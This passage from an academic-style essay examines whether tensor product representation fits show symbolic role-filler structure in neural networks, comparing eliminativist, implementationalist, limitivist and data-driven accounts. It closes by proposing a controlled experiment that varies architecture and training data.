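Defenders can reply that closely related designs can be compared without a measure of structure. A TP-Transformer, for example, is a Transformer with role vectors added, so it clearly has more built-in structure. But such comparisons can't support a general law relating the degree of structure to generalisation.

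### A broad family of formulas

A good fit can't show which kind of TPR a network uses. The formula that researchers fit takes the tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector, then applies a free matrix. By a standard theorem, this formula covers every method of combining the two vectors that is linear in each, meaning that doubling either vector doubles the result and adding two fillers adds their results. One such method is to rotate each filler by an amount that depends on its position.

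The family still excludes a great deal. There are

$$26^6=308{,}915{,}776$$

lists of six letters, and a network could in principle give each list an unrelated vector. A formula that adds one vector for each pairing of a letter with a place has only 26 × 6 = 156 vectors to work with. Almost all possible ways of encoding the lists would defeat it, so a close fit is informative.

But other theories also predict that vectors combine by addition. Zhang and McCoy compare TPRs with one of them, the Linear Representation Hypothesis, which much interpretability research assumes. Under this hypothesis, a network's vector is the sum of vectors for the concepts it encodes. If "polite as object" counts as one concept, the hypothesis predicts the same successful fits and edits as a TPR does. The main evidence for TPRs in particular is therefore the withheld-pair tests.

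Zhang and McCoy also argue that a separate concept for every pair would require an impractically large vocabulary. With 10,000 words and 1,000 roles, a network would need 10 million vectors, whereas a TPR would need 11,000 and a rule for combining them. This makes separate concepts less plausible but doesn't rule them out, especially for small sets such as the digits in an arithmetic problem.

### A free choice of roles

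The researcher chooses the role scheme, and could keep trying schemes until one fits. But a TPR with the wrong roles can still fit badly, even when extra roles give it many more numbers to adjust. The letter lists showed this, and McCoy and colleagues found the same in language models. For lists of nouns, a scheme in which each word's role is the word before it had 301 roles, but did substantially worse than a scheme with 12 roles based on position. When GPT-OSS worked on Python code, a scheme with 99 task-specific roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329 roles based on position.

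This shows that the method can reject a scheme, but it doesn't show what would make researchers reject TPRs. When every hand-written scheme failed on the SCAN network, Soulos and colleagues built ROLE to find another, instead of concluding that the network lacked roles. Lakatos would approve, because the new scheme also predicted how edits would change the network's output. But if researchers always respond to a failure by searching further, they can never establish that a network has no role-filler structure.

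The remedy is to publish the role scheme and the required accuracy before fitting anything. A researcher could develop the scheme on one set of trained networks and test it on a separate set. If the scheme then fell short of the required accuracy, the failure would count against the programme.

### What the rivals predict

Limitivism, the view that networks are approximately symbolic, has two older rivals. Eliminativists regard symbolic theories of the mind as "occasionally useful but often misleading", in the words of the psychologist James McClelland and others. Implementationalists think successful networks contain an exact symbol system.

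All three views can accommodate an edit that works 90% of the time. Eliminativists can point to the failures, implementationalists can call them noise, and limitivists can say that the network is approximately symbolic. The views differ more clearly over the remainder, meaning whatever is left of a network's vector after subtracting the fitted TPR:

- If symbols are only a rough description, the remainder should do important work, and deleting it should harm the network even on tasks that look symbolic.
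- If the network implements symbols exactly, the remainder is noise or irrelevant information, and deleting it should never harm performance on the task.
- If the network combines structure with degree, deleting the remainder should do little harm in arithmetic but more in ordinary language, unless the fitted TPR also allows graded roles and fillers.

McCoy and colleagues have already done part of this test. They ran GPT-OSS on fitted vectors, which in effect deleted the remainder, and the model lost little accuracy on the six symbolic tasks. This result counts against eliminativism for those tasks, but it can't distinguish between the other two views because none of the tasks needs graded structure. Running a model on fitted vectors during an ordinary conversation would reveal much more, but nobody yet has a role scheme for ordinary conversation.

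Limitivism is also hard to test, because McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit matters. If larger networks turned out to be no closer to exact symbols, this would refute only the version in which the limit is network size.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. They argue that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds solve, and that something like a neural network may describe how minds solve them.

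Their main reason is that networks now have abilities that once counted as evidence for symbols in the mind. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. These networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, including language, code and mathematics. On this account, much of the apparent structure comes from the data and the training. For example, a network trained on many categories defined by shape will learn the next category by shape too, but the same network will learn it by colour if the training labels are based on colour.

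This account only partly rivals the 2022 proposal, and McCoy helped write both papers. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks may implement symbols internally, and they ask for clearer criteria for when one system implements another. In practice, the two papers disagree about what to change. If Griffiths and colleagues are right, better training data and more varied practice should account for most of the improvement in any capable design. Networks with different designs should generalise differently even after identical training if built-in structure matters as much as the 2022 article holds.

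Symbolic training data can't be sufficient, because a simple grammar generated every SCAN command and the networks still failed. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge such failures and stress scale and practice across many tasks. They also report that people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models use trillions and are much less impressive when trained on human amounts. If practice can close this gap, designers have less reason to build in TPRs; otherwise, the case for built-in structure becomes stronger.

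### A decisive experiment

An experiment could separate these accounts by changing the design and the training data independently. It would compare four networks:

1. **Plain:** a Transformer with a good relative position encoding.
2. **Explicit roles:** a Transformer with built-in TPRs and a bias towards using them. Supporters of the programme would choose the design in advance, so that they couldn't later blame a poor choice by others.
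3. **Gate control:** the same network, except that each attention head computes its multiplying vector from the content it has fetched instead of from the position receiving it. The network multiplies just as often, but the multiplying vector no longer labels the relation between the two positions.
4. **All-or-none roles:** the explicit-role network, limited to one role at a time from a fixed list.

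Researchers would build each of the four designs with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights, adjusting the layers so that the designs match in size. They would train them on 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion words, the smallest of which is at the top of the human range. Half of the networks would train on ordinary text. The other half would train on the same amount of text, with part of it replaced by miniature languages whose words keep changing their meanings, as in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning. This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 conditions, each with several random starts. Every design would get the same number of tuning trials, and researchers would choose its settings using a separate set of withheld combinations.

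To control what the networks are trained on, researchers would add several hundred invented nouns to the training text. Half would appear only as subjects and half only as objects, and the test would put each noun in the other role. In a second test, an invented word that introduces a clause would appear only inside objects during training and only inside subjects during testing. This matters because meta-learning failed on new sentence structures. A third test, for the Continuity Principle, would use an artificial version of French liaison, in which a consonant appears when the sum of its strengths in two neighbouring words exceeds a threshold. The networks would be tested on pairs of words that never appeared together in training.

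The main result would be a ratio of error rates on the withheld combinations:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{errors with explicit roles}}{\text{errors with the gate control}}$$

A ratio of error rates is better than a difference in accuracy, because differences shrink as all networks approach 100%. If the control's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and that of the network with explicit roles falls from 5% to 0.5%, the gap shrinks from 5 points to half a point, but explicit roles still halve the errors. Researchers would calculate the same ratio against the plain network, since explicit roles would be of little use if they beat only the control.

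Researchers would also look inside the networks. Before the behavioural tests, they would fit a TPR formula with a published role scheme and use it to calculate the vector that each invented noun should have in its missing role. Unlike in earlier withheld-pair tests, the network itself would never have trained on these combinations. If shared parts make generalisation possible, the network should make most of its mistakes on nouns whose actual vectors are far from the calculated ones. Researchers would then delete the role information and, separately, the remainder, and compare the damage from each deletion with that from deleting random parts of the same size. They would also make the same edits to the plain and explicit-role networks and count the successes and unwanted changes.

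| Account | Explicit roles | Varied practice | Inside the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocompositional computing | ρ stays well below 1 at every scale, and graded roles win on the liaison test | Helps, but leaves an advantage for explicit roles | Missing shared parts predict errors, and deleting roles causes them |
| Symbols eliminated | ρ approaches 1 as networks and data grow | Helps without creating exact structure | Networks can generalise without shared parts, and deleting the remainder does harm |
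| Symbols implemented exactly | All-or-none roles do at least as well as graded ones | Helps only if it produces exact structure | Every network that generalises has shared parts, and deleting the remainder does no harm |
| Griffiths and colleagues | ρ moves close to 1 once both networks have varied practice | Greatly reduces errors in every design | Left open |

The results might count against only part of the programme. If ρ approached 1 but shared parts still predicted which nouns a network got wrong, the case for building in TPRs would fail, but the theory of what successful networks learn would survive. The worst result would be networks that handle the withheld combinations at every size but lack the shared parts that the published scheme describes. Supporters could still propose another role scheme, but by Lakatos's standard they would have to use it to predict something new.
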